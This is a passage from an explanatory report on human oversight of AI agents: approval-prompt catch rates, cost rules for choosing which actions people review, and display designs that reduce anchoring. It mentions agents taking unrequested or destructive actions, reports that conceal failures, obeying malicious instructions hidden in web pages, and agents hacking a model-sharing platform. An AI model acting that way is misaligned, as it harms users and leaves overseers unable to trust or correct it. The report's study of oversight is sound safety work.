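Independent experiments have found much higher catch rates than Anthropic did. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny 12 agent actions each. Half of the actions broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send a file that turns out to contain the raw invoices. The 20 volunteers who saw a conventional prompt, with a short description of the action, approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests (55%), a catch rate of 45%. They also refused 10 of 120 harmless requests, a false alarm rate of 8.3%. Displays with more information reduced unsafe approvals to between 24% and 43%, depending on the display.

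Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people outside the software industry in a preregistered study. In one part, 34 participants approved or denied each of 18 actions by an assistant during a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants blocked 59.6% of these seven actions and 5.9% of the necessary ones.

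Participants' decisions varied widely between actions, which the average doesn't show. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, an unrequested action that most people would probably welcome. Only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Excluding the phone call, participants blocked 68% of the unrequested actions.

Outside academia, the developer Alex Wauters built a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) covers more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. The average player missed a third of the threats, and 7% of players approved everything. About 35% caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Some of the other players who caught every threat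 had denied every command.

| Study | What the reviewers were doing | Share of bad requests | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Taking part in a coding study | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | Reviewing an agent's actions | 50% | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | Supervising a simulated day | 39% | 59.6% |
| Wauters | Playing a game about spotting threats | About 34% | About 67% |

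The most obvious difference is how often bad requests appeared. When a third or half of the requests are bad, people soon learn to expect them. Anthropic's testers saw one bad request among possibly dozens of harmless ones, and had no reason to look for it. They also had coding work to do, while participants in the other studies only had to review.

Expecting danger seems to matter more than being able to recognise it. Players of Wauters's game, who were forewarned, stopped 88.3% of the plainly destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on a machine. Anthropic's testers, who were not warned, stopped 13.6% of the commands that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous. The comparison is rough because the commands differed and the players probably knew more than average. They chose to play a game about agent security, and many may have found it through the programmers' forum Hacker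 News. But it is hard to explain so wide a gap by knowledge alone.

Anthropic's set-up is therefore the closest of the four to how an approval prompt is used in a real product. Real overseers don't know when a dangerous command will come, and they may go weeks without seeing one. The higher catch rates show how much people can catch when they are looking for trouble.

High alertness also causes false alarms. If the invented company's programmers behaved like Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, they would stop 45 of the 100 dangerous requests but also refuse more than 4,100 harmless ones, or over 90 for each dangerous one they stopped. Most programmers wouldn't put up with that for long. They would start refusing fewer requests, and would probably stop fewer dangerous ones too.

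### How much weight the 13.6% can bear

The true catch rate could be higher than the one Anthropic measured, because its testers had nothing of their own at risk. A programmer whose thesis or payroll is on the disk has more reason to read the prompt than someone paid to finish a coding study. But the true rate could also be lower. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and real programmers may answer far more prompts in a week than the testers did in a session.

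It also isn't clear who the testers were. Anthropic's article calls them "paid professional testers", but the caption to its chart, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, calls them "paid developers". Someone who tests software for a living may not be able to read a shell command. If many of the testers couldn't, some of the 86% who approved the command were confused rather than tired or inattentive, and a clearer prompt would help them more than rest would.

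Because each person saw only one planted command, the experiment gives a good estimate of the average catch rate (chance alone would move the 13.6% by only about two points either way) but can't show how that rate varies between people. Perhaps about one tester in seven is careful and catches nearly everything, or perhaps every tester catches about one dangerous command in seven. In the first case, an organisation could give the risky decisions to its careful people, while in the second it would have to change the task. Planting two commands per person would help distinguish the cases, since about 143 testers would catch both in the first case and only about 19 in the second. However, anyone who caught the first command would be on guard for the next.

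Anthropic also doesn't report the false alarm rate, which is a more serious gap. A tester who refuses 5% of all prompts at random will catch about 5% of the dangerous ones, so without knowing how often testers refused harmless prompts, we can't tell whether the late-session figure means they could still distinguish the dangerous prompts slightly or not at all.

People don't always agree on what counts as dangerous. For *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reviewers labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Anthropic avoided most of this problem by planting commands it regarded as clearly dangerous, but its announcement doesn't list them, so outsiders can't judge how clear the danger was. Results for blatant commands may also overstate how well human reviewers, auto mode or both catch subtler harm.

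Anthropic tested its own product and published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so it benefited from a low human score. The vendor recorded the testers' decisions, which offers some protection against bias, but nobody outside the company has repeated the experiment. Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. He also points out that auto mode still let 11% of the commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider safety claims, especially about malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

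Anthropic also has some evidence from people's own projects. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. These users had something to lose, which answers one objection to the experiment. But they chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model rather than a person graded the harm. The figures also exclude any harmful actions that users stopped, so they can't be used to calculate a catch rate.

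The 13.6% figure is therefore uncertain, but the ranking of the two reviewers is more reliable. To match auto mode on commands like those in the experiment, people working on their own projects would have to catch about six and a half times as many as the testers did. Even Wauters's forewarned players caught only two-thirds of all threats, though they came close to auto mode's rate on the blatant ones.

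The experiment measured the ordinary clicking that most approval prompts get, so it doesn't show that a careful person is worse than the machine. Anthropic wrote in March that for somebody who carefully reviews every action, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression", and in August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. An organisation that believes its reviewers do better can test this by planting a few known mistakes among their real prompts.

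## Choosing which actions go to a person

Since people catch few dangerous requests when every request needs their approval, an organisation needs to choose which ones a person should review. But it should first check that the reviewer could stop the harm.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

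- Causal power means that the overseer can change what the system does or what results from it. A broken stop button gives only the appearance of this power.
- Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would do.
- Self-control means being able to choose an action and carry it out, which includes being able to keep paying attention.
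- Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests their due weight.

The programmer in the clean-up example had causal power, because a refusal would have blocked the command. The other three conditions are less certain. The symbol for the home directory was on the screen, but that gives epistemic access only to someone who knows what it means. Self-control may be gone by the two-hundredth prompt of the day. The programmer's intentions were also mixed, because they wanted to protect the disk but also to finish the job.

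Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough for a given job. Their paper is a conceptual analysis without an experiment. The conditions are still a useful test to apply before designing a prompt, because strength in one can't make up for the absence of another. For example, an overseer needs both a working button and the knowledge of when to press it, so better explanations won't help if the button is disconnected.

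The conditions may also affect one another. In an experiment on overseeing a drone, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash. These are findings about perceptions, so they don't show that the participants would have overseen the drone any worse. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests a similar link for intentions. Motivating and satisfying work may make good intentions more likely, although designers can't prevent someone with bad motives from doing the job badly.

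### A hiring manager as overseer

Gaube and colleagues offer a template that an organisation can fill in for a particular system. It covers the task, the AI system, the people and the organisation, then the overseers and how they monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene.

One of their worked examples is a system that transcribes recorded job interviews and rates each applicant's fit with the job from 0 to 100%. Poor sound causes errors in the transcript, and there are even more when the applicant's first language isn't English, so a good applicant can get a low score. A hiring manager uses the scores to decide whom to invite, but is free to ignore them.

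This manager's task gets harder from handover to error detection to synergy. In a handover, the transcription fails visibly and the manager watches the recording instead. Error detection is harder because the score looks normal, so the manager has to suspect that an applicant with 54% deserved 80%. For synergy, the manager must correct such scores and also leave sound ones alone, even when they contradict a first impression.

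Monitoring works only if the manager has the right information, notices it and interprets it correctly. A warning tool reports the sound quality and the share of words the system got wrong, though a live tool could only estimate that share, because an exact figure requires a correct transcript for comparison. The manager then has to notice the warning among many applicants and work out whether the garbled words changed the score, which a misheard job title might do but a misheard "um" probably wouldn't.

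To intervene, the overseer needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the action has to be practical at the time. If 600 people each record a 15-minute interview, watching every recording takes 150 hours, so the AI system would save the manager no time. Watching only the interviews that the tool flags would be much quicker, but the tool looks for bad transcripts, not unfair scores. If the scoring model picked up a bias from the 1,000 earlier applicants it was trained on, it could score a perfectly transcribed interview unfairly, and the tool would not flag it.

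A manager looking at one interview at a time would probably never see that bias, because it appears only as a pattern across many applicants. The example therefore also has a systemic layer, in which a technician monitors fairness measures for whole groups, and a compliance layer, in which officers assess whether a reported pattern is really a fairness problem. Sending the manager more individual scores would be a poor substitute for either layer. An organisation should therefore decide at which layer people can detect a given harm before choosing which cases to send them.

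The manager's intentions may also be a problem. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar HR manager who must correct unfairness and also invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable. In the template's example, the manager is also responsible for filling the job quickly.

Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other, which is useful to know before launch. But the template's co-authors filled it in themselves, and they didn't measure whether using it reduced harm.

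### When there is too much to read

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people have to review agents while they run, because checking the final output misses many serious or irreversible mistakes. But agents work faster than anyone can read, so nobody can review as much as would be ideal.

AI agents can produce far more than one person can review. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in about five days, an average of more than nine a minute. At ten seconds each, one person would need about 194 hours to read them, or 24 eight-hour days.

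A rota of five people could just about have kept up with the average rate, though not with the peak on 11 July. Ten seconds is enough to read a message but seldom enough to understand the work it belongs to. To understand the agents' work, METR used about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, each from an individual agent. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which meant about 72 transcripts per person per day. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as "often-unreliable". They were also reconstructing events afterwards, so no agent was waiting for their approval.

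The incident shows that adding reviewers won't make step-by-step approval workable for a large group of agents. It didn't test human reviewers, so we can't estimate their catch rate from it. Gaube and colleagues similarly say that real-time oversight of systems of many interacting agents may be infeasible, and that guardrails set before deployment may be needed as well.

Speed can have the same effect even when the volume isn't high. Sterz and colleagues note that an overseer with only a split second to override an output may lose their causal power as well as their chance to think.

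### Where to put the checks

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. All used agents for work at least weekly. They set limits before a task, planned it with the agent and reviewed the result afterwards. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, and when they did, they mostly glanced at its logs or noticed that it was taking unusually long.

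This fits poorly with Anthropic's suggestion that experienced users replace approval with active monitoring. However, 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and the group mostly gave their agents small tasks that left little to watch. They may monitor more closely now if they give agents longer tasks.

**Limits set in advance** take none of the overseer's attention while the agent runs, and they work as well for a thousand agents as for one. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while another had hardly touched the settings. Limits stop only the harms that somebody foresaw. Some are only instructions to the model, and one developer said that the agent sometimes follows instructions and sometimes goes off on a tangent. A deny rule doesn't depend on the model following instructions. Strict limits also block legitimate work, which gives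 users a reason to loosen them.

**Approval by plan** replaces many small decisions with one about the user's goals, and Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single actions. The developers in the study questioned the agent's design choices, broke large jobs into parts they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the crucial piece of code themselves when the agent's plan kept missing the main issue. One explained that settling the design up front was better than changing the code later.

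But several of the developers then treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done. Dhanorkar and colleagues call this a heuristic, or mental shortcut, because it replaces checking the code with the easier task of checking the plan. One developer looked at the plan and the result and didn't care what the agent did in between. But another developer had seen an agent make an important technical decision and forget it hours later, and a third said that after 30 minutes or an hour, agents start doing things nobody asked for. Mitchell and colleagues add that agents' reports can conceal failures.

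The interviews show that the habit exists but not how much harm it does, because the researchers didn't measure how often agents departed from their plans. Even an agent that follows its plan can cause damage if the plan is vague. A programmer who reads "Remove unused folders" wouldn't know about the `~/` at the end of the command. A plan that names the exact folders would be safer, because a program could then block the deletion of any folder that isn't on the list.

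**Review in batches**, for example at the end of a task, lets a person see related changes together and choose when to look at them. It works well when the user can still undo the changes or hold them back, but it comes too late for an email the agent has already sent. The developers talked about this kind of review more than any other, and their thoroughness depended on the stakes. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a demo.

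Batches can also grow quickly. After each fix, the developers felt they had to review the code again, because the agent might have changed something else. Reviewing 2,000 lines of code, then reviewing them again after each of four rounds of fixes, means reading 10,000 lines. Many developers coped by skimming or by trusting the code if it passed its tests. Tests are good evidence about what they cover, but they could all pass after the agent had deleted the user's photographs. Reading everything doesn't guarantee epistemic access either. One developer reviewed every line of a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and concluded that the lines "looked legit".

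**Review of irreversible actions only** saves people's attention for cases where nobody can repair the damage later. If 0.8% of the invented company's 50,000 requests were irreversible, as in Anthropic's developer data, its programmers would review 400 a year. At two minutes each, this would take about 13 hours, compared with 139 hours to review every request for ten seconds.

It can be hard to tell which actions are irreversible. A command to delete a folder looks the same whether or not there is a backup. Reading a file of passwords changes nothing on the disk, but if the passwords leak to an outsider, the leak can't be undone. Several steps that each look minor can also combine to cause harm. Many irreversible actions are trivial, such as sending a colleague a routine message, so the list of actions that go to a person needs to take account of severity too.

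**Random sampling** requires a predictable amount of reviewing and lets an organisation estimate how often things go wrong, including in ways nobody thought to look for, but it is poor at preventing individual harms. If the invented company reviewed a random 2% of its requests, those 1,000 requests would include two of the 100 dangerous ones on average, with a 13% chance of including none. If reviewers with perfect judgement found no dangerous requests among 1,000, the company could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 0.3%. It could be less confident with real reviewers, who miss some dangerous requests.

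Sterz and colleagues suggest selecting cases by their content instead. In hiring, a support tool could clear the obviously fair evaluations and leave the manager with far fewer to check. But the manager would never see an unfair evaluation that the tool wrongly cleared. Checking a small random sample of the cleared cases would help show how often that happens.

**Stops that the agent requests** let it ask the user about a gap it has found in its instructions. The developers found it hard to know in advance how much detail an agent needed, and the agent didn't always infer things that seemed obvious to them. A well-timed question can prevent hours of wasted work. According to Mitchell and colleagues, Anthropic's approach to user control emphasises such requests, along with user input at the start.

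These stops have a serious weakness as a safety check, because the agent has to recognise a danger before it can ask about it. One developer estimated that the agent was wrong about its reasons 10% of the time and still sounded very confident. An agent has no reason to stop if it mistakes the home directory for an unused folder or is following a malicious instruction hidden in a web page.

### When a review is worth its cost

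Whichever method selects the actions, the harm each review prevents should outweigh the time and attention it takes. Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful and *L* the loss if a harmful action goes ahead. The expected loss from allowing the action without a review is then *pL*.

Asking a person costs *c* in time. (The letter *c* stood for the catch rate in the earlier sums; here the catch rate is *h*.) If the action is harmful, the person misses it with probability 1 − *h*, which leaves an average loss of *p*(1 − *h*)*L*. If the action is harmless, the person wrongly blocks it with probability *f*, the false alarm rate, at a cost of *D*. Review is therefore cheaper than no review when

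*c* + *p*(1 − *h*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*fD* < *pL*.

Rearranging gives the rule for sending an action to a person:

*p* · *L* · *h* > *c* + (1 − *p*) · *f* · *D*.

The left side is the loss the review prevents on average, and the right side is what the review costs. If an overseer lacks causal power or doesn't know what to look for, *h* is close to zero and hardly any actions are worth sending to them.

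Suppose a harmful action costs $10,000, a review costs $2 (two minutes at $60 an hour), the reviewer wrongly blocks 5% of harmless actions, and each wrong block costs $20. Under the rule, a review is worthwhile when the chance of harm, *p*, is above (*c* + *fD*) / (*Lh* + *fD*). This threshold is 3/5,001, or about 0.06%, for a reviewer who catches half of the harmful actions, and 3/501, or about 0.6%, for one who catches only 5%. In the invented company, 0.2% of requests are dangerous, so an average request is worth sending to the first reviewer but not to the second.

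Reducing the loss from a mistake can make review unnecessary. If a backup cuts the cost of a bad deletion from $10,000 to $50, even the reviewer who catches half of the bad deletions should see a deletion only if its chance of causing harm is above about 11.5%.

The rule compares a review with letting the action through, but an organisation can also block the action automatically. That costs (1 − *p*)*D* on average, because it stops every harmless action too. With the same costs and a false alarm rate of 5%, the cheapest choice depends on the chance of harm and the catch rate:

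| Catch rate | Allow if the chance of harm is | Ask a person if it is | Block if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 0.06% | 0.06% to 0.34% | above 0.34% |
| 13.6% (Anthropic's testers) | below 0.2% | never | above 0.2% |
| 5% | below 0.2% | never | above 0.2% |

With these costs, asking a person can be the cheapest choice only if the person catches more than about 15% of harmful actions. A weaker reviewer may still be better than no check, but whenever an action is risky enough to justify the review, blocking it costs even less.

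The result changes when wrongly blocking an action is expensive. Suppose a payment would lose $10,000 if it went to a fraudster, but refusing a genuine one costs $500 in penalties. Then even a reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful actions is the cheapest option when the chance of harm is between about 2% and 5%. Human review is most useful when allowing and refusing can both be serious mistakes. When refusing does little harm, as with a request to delete a home directory, an automatic block is usually better.

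The costs in these examples are invented, and the chance of harm is hard to estimate for a single action. An organisation can estimate it for types of action, using past incidents and random samples, but could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. An error that large would matter as much as the difference between a reviewer who catches 50% and one who catches 5%.

The rule also treats each action separately, although every extra prompt may make the reviewer less attentive to the others. If the invented company's programmers review all 50,000 requests and catch 13.6% of the 100 dangerous ones, they stop about 14. If they instead review a shortlist of 1,000 requests that includes 60 of the dangerous ones, and catch half of those, they stop 30.

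No experiment has shown that a shorter list alone would raise the catch rate that far. The volunteers and players who caught around half or more of the bad requests were looking for them, and at least a third of the requests they saw were bad, compared with 6% on this shortlist. But if the programmers caught only a quarter of the dangerous requests on the shortlist, they would still stop 15, slightly more than they would by reviewing everything, with one-fiftieth as many requests to review.

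## Deciding what the overseer sees, and when

Once the invented company has cut its 50,000 requests to a shortlist of 1,000, it has to decide what its programmers see with each one. The screen could show the proposed action alone, or add the agent's reasons, a second model's verdict and a confidence score. Some kinds of help make people worse at catching the system's mistakes, and the effect also depends on whether the help arrives before or after a person has formed a view.

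### How an answer steers the person checking it

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Take the applicant who deserved 80% but got 54% from the hiring system. A manager who watches the interview first has to work out how good the applicant is, but one who sees the score first tends to ask whether 54% is reasonable. An awkward pause then seems to explain the low score, and the manager may stop watching once the score seems plausible. Even a manager who disagrees may raise the score only to 60%. Unlike automation bias, anchoring doesn't require much faith in the system.

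*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) argues that explanations can lead people to accept more of a system's answers, right and wrong alike. Explanations are supposed to help people notice when the system's reasons are bad, but few people make the effort to analyse every one. Most form a general impression of how competent the system is, and the presence of an explanation can improve that impression regardless of its content.

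This is easy to miss because overall accuracy can improve while the person becomes a worse overseer. In the earlier DocBot example, the reviewing doctor accepted 81 of the 90 correct plans and 4 of the 10 wrong ones, which left 87 patients with a correct plan. Suppose DocBot now adds a fluent explanation to each plan, and the doctor accepts 86 of the correct plans and 7 of the wrong ones. The total rises to 89, so the hospital concludes that explanations help. But the doctor now catches only 30% of the wrong plans, down from 60%.

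### Evidence instead of a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested which parts of an AI system's output help a person check facts. They asked paid online raters whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models was accurate. They also built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict.

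The fact-checker's accuracy was 87.7%, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while a majority vote of raters reached 71.3%. A sensible organisation would send those sentences to a person, so the researchers used them to compare nine kinds of assistance with none, giving each to a separate group of about 72 people.

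The only assistance that clearly helped was showing raters the search results and selected quotations, without the fact-checker's reasoning or verdict. These raters averaged 73.3% accuracy, against 69.3% for unassisted raters. They did better where the hidden verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse where it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). The unassisted figures are slightly inconsistent. If the fact-checker was right on 60.5% of sentences, overall unassisted accuracy should be about 67%, not 69.3%, so the size of the gain is less certain than figures given to one decimal place would imply.

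Raters who also saw the reasoning and the verdict scored 86% when the fact-checker was right, the best result of any group. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. A verdict with a confidence score also misled people, even though the screen warned that the rating could be incorrect. Two arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", neither helped nor harmed raters, who may have ignored them.

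A quotation probably helps because a rater can compare it with the sentence in a few seconds, whereas checking a paragraph of reasoning means redoing the reasoning. This difference may also be why researchers disagree about explanations. Jain and colleagues cite *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) for the idea that over-reliance often reflects a rational trade-off between effort and benefit. If so, an explanation should help when it makes a wrong answer easier to expose, and do harm when accepting that answer is still easiest.

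Showing only evidence may help raters, but the result is uncertain. It was the best of nine formats tested, so its margin over no help (p = 0.023) is less convincing than if it had been the only one. In a follow-up, raters with evidence judged the low-confidence sentences and the fact-checker judged the rest. Together they reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when unassisted raters judged the low-confidence sentences. But the unassisted ratings came from an earlier round, when the pool of raters had less practice.

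Practice mattered a lot. In a later round, unassisted raters scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. Seeing the evidence no longer measurably helped raters, and the full display with verdict and confidence made them worse. An organisation that tests displays on beginners may therefore choose the wrong one for its experienced staff.

A larger experiment from October 2026 suggests that the danger extends beyond fact-checking. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is being deceptive. They tested two kinds of help. In one, raters saw up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale but no confidence score. In the other, each question was split into parts, and the model filled in the parts it was confident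 about and left the rest to the rater.

| | No help | Candidate answers | Question in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where the model was wrong | About 36% | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Unsafe agent plans correctly judged | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

These figures are for the joint answer of three raters. Overall accuracy barely changed when the raters saw candidate answers, but the number of items that they got right and the model got wrong fell from about 500 to about 280. Higher accuracy on the items the model had right offset most of this loss, as in the DocBot example.

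Hiding the model's top answer didn't solve the problem. When that answer was wrong and another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on a set of questions about lying, and 16% on a set about values in conversations. The method that split questions into parts was meant to leave the difficult parts to people, but on questions about culture it filled in 96% of them, so people mostly checked answers instead of contributing their own judgement.

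Shi and colleagues describe these as observational comparisons, so the help may not have caused the whole drop. Each method also used a different model, so we can't tell which method is worse. Still, the pattern matches what Jain and colleagues found with verdicts and reasoning. Neither study examined people approving an agent's actions at work, although judging whether an agent's plan is unsafe is a similar task.

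### When the overseer has other information

The most encouraging evidence comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that turns its records on a family into a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool marked the most serious cases for mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to override it. A technical fault caused the tool to miscalculate some of its inputs, often reading them as zero, and show workers the wrong scores.

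*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores afterwards and compared them with workers' decisions on 11,802 reports. Workers overrode the tool, by not investigating, in 34% of all the cases it marked as mandatory and 43% of those it marked by mistake.

Workers did better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score (the one the tool should have displayed) was higher, and around 30% of the others. Even the true score could be wrong about a child, but the results of the investigations support the workers' choices. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families they visited, and for 15% of the others in that range.

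The workers didn't need to know that the tool was faulty, because they had heard the call and could open the county's records, which held the correct information even when the tool had read it as zero. Someone who has just heard an alarming account of a child's injuries has a reason to send an investigator whatever the score is. But the workers weren't simply ignoring the tool. After it was introduced, they investigated 71% of the cases it should have marked as mandatory, up from 58% before.

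This is good evidence that people can correct a system in real, high-stakes work, which most of the experiments can't show. But the researchers couldn't vary the conditions, many of the errors were small, and more than half of the false alerts still led to an investigation. Except at the top of the scale, workers did little to correct scores that were too high. The workers had also learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people who learn the job with the tool would do as well.

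It is also unclear what an explanation would have done. A worker who saw "previous reports: 0" for a family they knew well might have discovered the fault. Or they might have trusted the neat summary and not opened the records.

A programmer at an approval prompt usually has less information than these workers, because the agent writes both the command and its description. The nearest equivalent of the county's records is a preview of the file changes, like the one in Zhong and colleagues' system. The preview would be accurate even if the agent had misunderstood its own command.

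### Making people think before they agree

Another approach, called cognitive forcing functions, leaves the information alone and changes what the person has to do. Doctors used these functions, in forms such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs, before anyone applied them to AI.

Buçinca and colleagues tested three with 199 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. One group had no AI. Two saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation straight away, in one case with a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. The other three had to do something first:

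- decide alone, then see the suggestion and revise their choice if they wished
- click a button if they wanted to see the suggestion
- wait 30 seconds for it to appear.

People in these three groups followed wrong suggestions significantly less often than people who saw the explanation straight away, but they still sometimes followed a bad suggestion when they would have chosen better alone.

Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, finding them harder and liking and trusting them less. The forcing functions also worked best for people who enjoy mental effort, so they may help least with the overseers who need them most.

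The experiment gives stronger evidence for forcing functions as a group than for any particular one. Its participants had no stake in the meals, and the online task was too short to show whether people would learn to get round the extra step after a few weeks.

An oversight system can ask overseers to **record their own view before they see the AI's**, which is the most direct protection against anchoring. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this partly because it leaves a record that someone can check later. But it can take up all the time the AI was supposed to save, as it would for a hiring manager who had to watch every interview. People are also likely to resent doing a job that a machine has apparently already done.

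For an agent, the step can be much smaller. Before the clean-up, the programmer could spend half a minute listing the three folders that should be deleted. A program could then check the agent's command against the list.

Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025), in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, object that a person who judges first becomes anchored on their own view instead. They must then make sense of the AI's answer, which can also introduce bias. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it is a good one where the aim is synergy, because the person may reject advice that is better than their own judgement. Where the job is to catch dangerous errors, trusting one's own view too much is usually less serious than deferring too much to the AI.

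**Choosing whether to see the AI's answer** adds almost no work, since it takes one click. It may also preserve goodwill, because people can resist advice they didn't ask for. This option has some experimental support as one of the three designs, but it doesn't break the habit of not thinking first, since someone in a hurry can click the button every time. At an approval prompt, the design can hide the agent's reasons or a second model's verdict, but it can't hide the action.

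Overseers can also **answer a question before approving**. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking "what evidence would change your mind?" or "what assumption does this approval rest on?" at high-stakes moments. A programmer who has to name the assumption might write that everything on the list is inside the project, and then check whether that is true. A useful answer takes perhaps 30 seconds, but after the tenth request many people would probably type "looks fine" without thinking. Holmberg and colleagues describe a similar tool that bases its questions on the person's own analysis, so they would be harder to answer by reflex. Neither paper tests whether such questions help people catch more errors, so this is the least supported of the options.

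The last option is to **show the raw actions beside the agent's summary**. Mitchell and colleagues propose checking summaries against action logs in later audits. Showing both during the work would let the overseer catch any difference in time. People tend to welcome extra information, so this should cause little resentment, but reading the log can take hours on a long task. A program that highlights only the mismatches would shorten the reading. This option has indirect support from the advantage of showing evidence in fact-checking and from Hossain and colleagues' finding that more informative displays reduced unsafe approvals. However, raw logs are of little use to an overseer who can't read them.

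A less demanding variation is to leave out part of the explanation. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two studies, in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI's suggestions. People could check the answers themselves in both tasks, but an overseer may not be able to check an unfamiliar command.

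Any of these steps is practical only after an organisation has decided which actions deserve a person's attention. An extra 30 seconds on each of the invented company's 50,000 requests would take about 417 hours a year, compared with just over eight hours for the shortlist of 1,000. Annoying programmers also matters less with the shortlist, because people who meet the step a few times a week have less reason to look for a way to turn it off. A company that chooses its design by user satisfaction will tend to remove the steps that work, because users like them less.

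### What a new interface changed for overseers

Overseers' own wishes are an only partly reliable guide to what they should see. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* reports a study in which twelve people with grading experience, in four groups, checked an AI system's marks on student tests and then designed a better interface on paper. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Most began by re-marking every answer themselves, which they found inefficient and frustrating. One said the layout had made them fall back on their old grading habits.

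In their designs, two groups removed the accept and reject buttons for individual tests and kept only a button to finish the task, so that nobody would feel obliged to judge every answer. All four grouped or sorted the tests to highlight the important ones, such as those of students close to failing. Participants also asked for explanations and confidence scores, but combining these with a verdict made DeepMind's raters more likely to follow a wrong answer. The workshops didn't measure whether any of the designs would help people find more errors.

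Some of the same researchers then tried the ideas in real work. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Besides teaching, the tutors reviewed 159 students' conversations with an AI learning assistant and wrote feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. Each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week. In the ninth week, the researchers made six changes.

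| Change | What it offered the tutors | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | A choice of which conversations to review | Tutors valued the control and focused on more interesting cases |
| Peer sharing | A page for discussing conversations with other tutors | It created a sense of community |
| Feedback inbox | Comments on their own reviews | Tutors found it useful but wanted it more often |
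| Save for later | A place to keep conversations | It drew little comment, though one tutor used it to bring cases to colleagues |
| Student messaging | A way to write to the student | It allowed more direct help, but students couldn't reply |
| Change to the assistant | One update based on the tutors' feedback | The work seemed more meaningful, but tutors wanted continuous updates |

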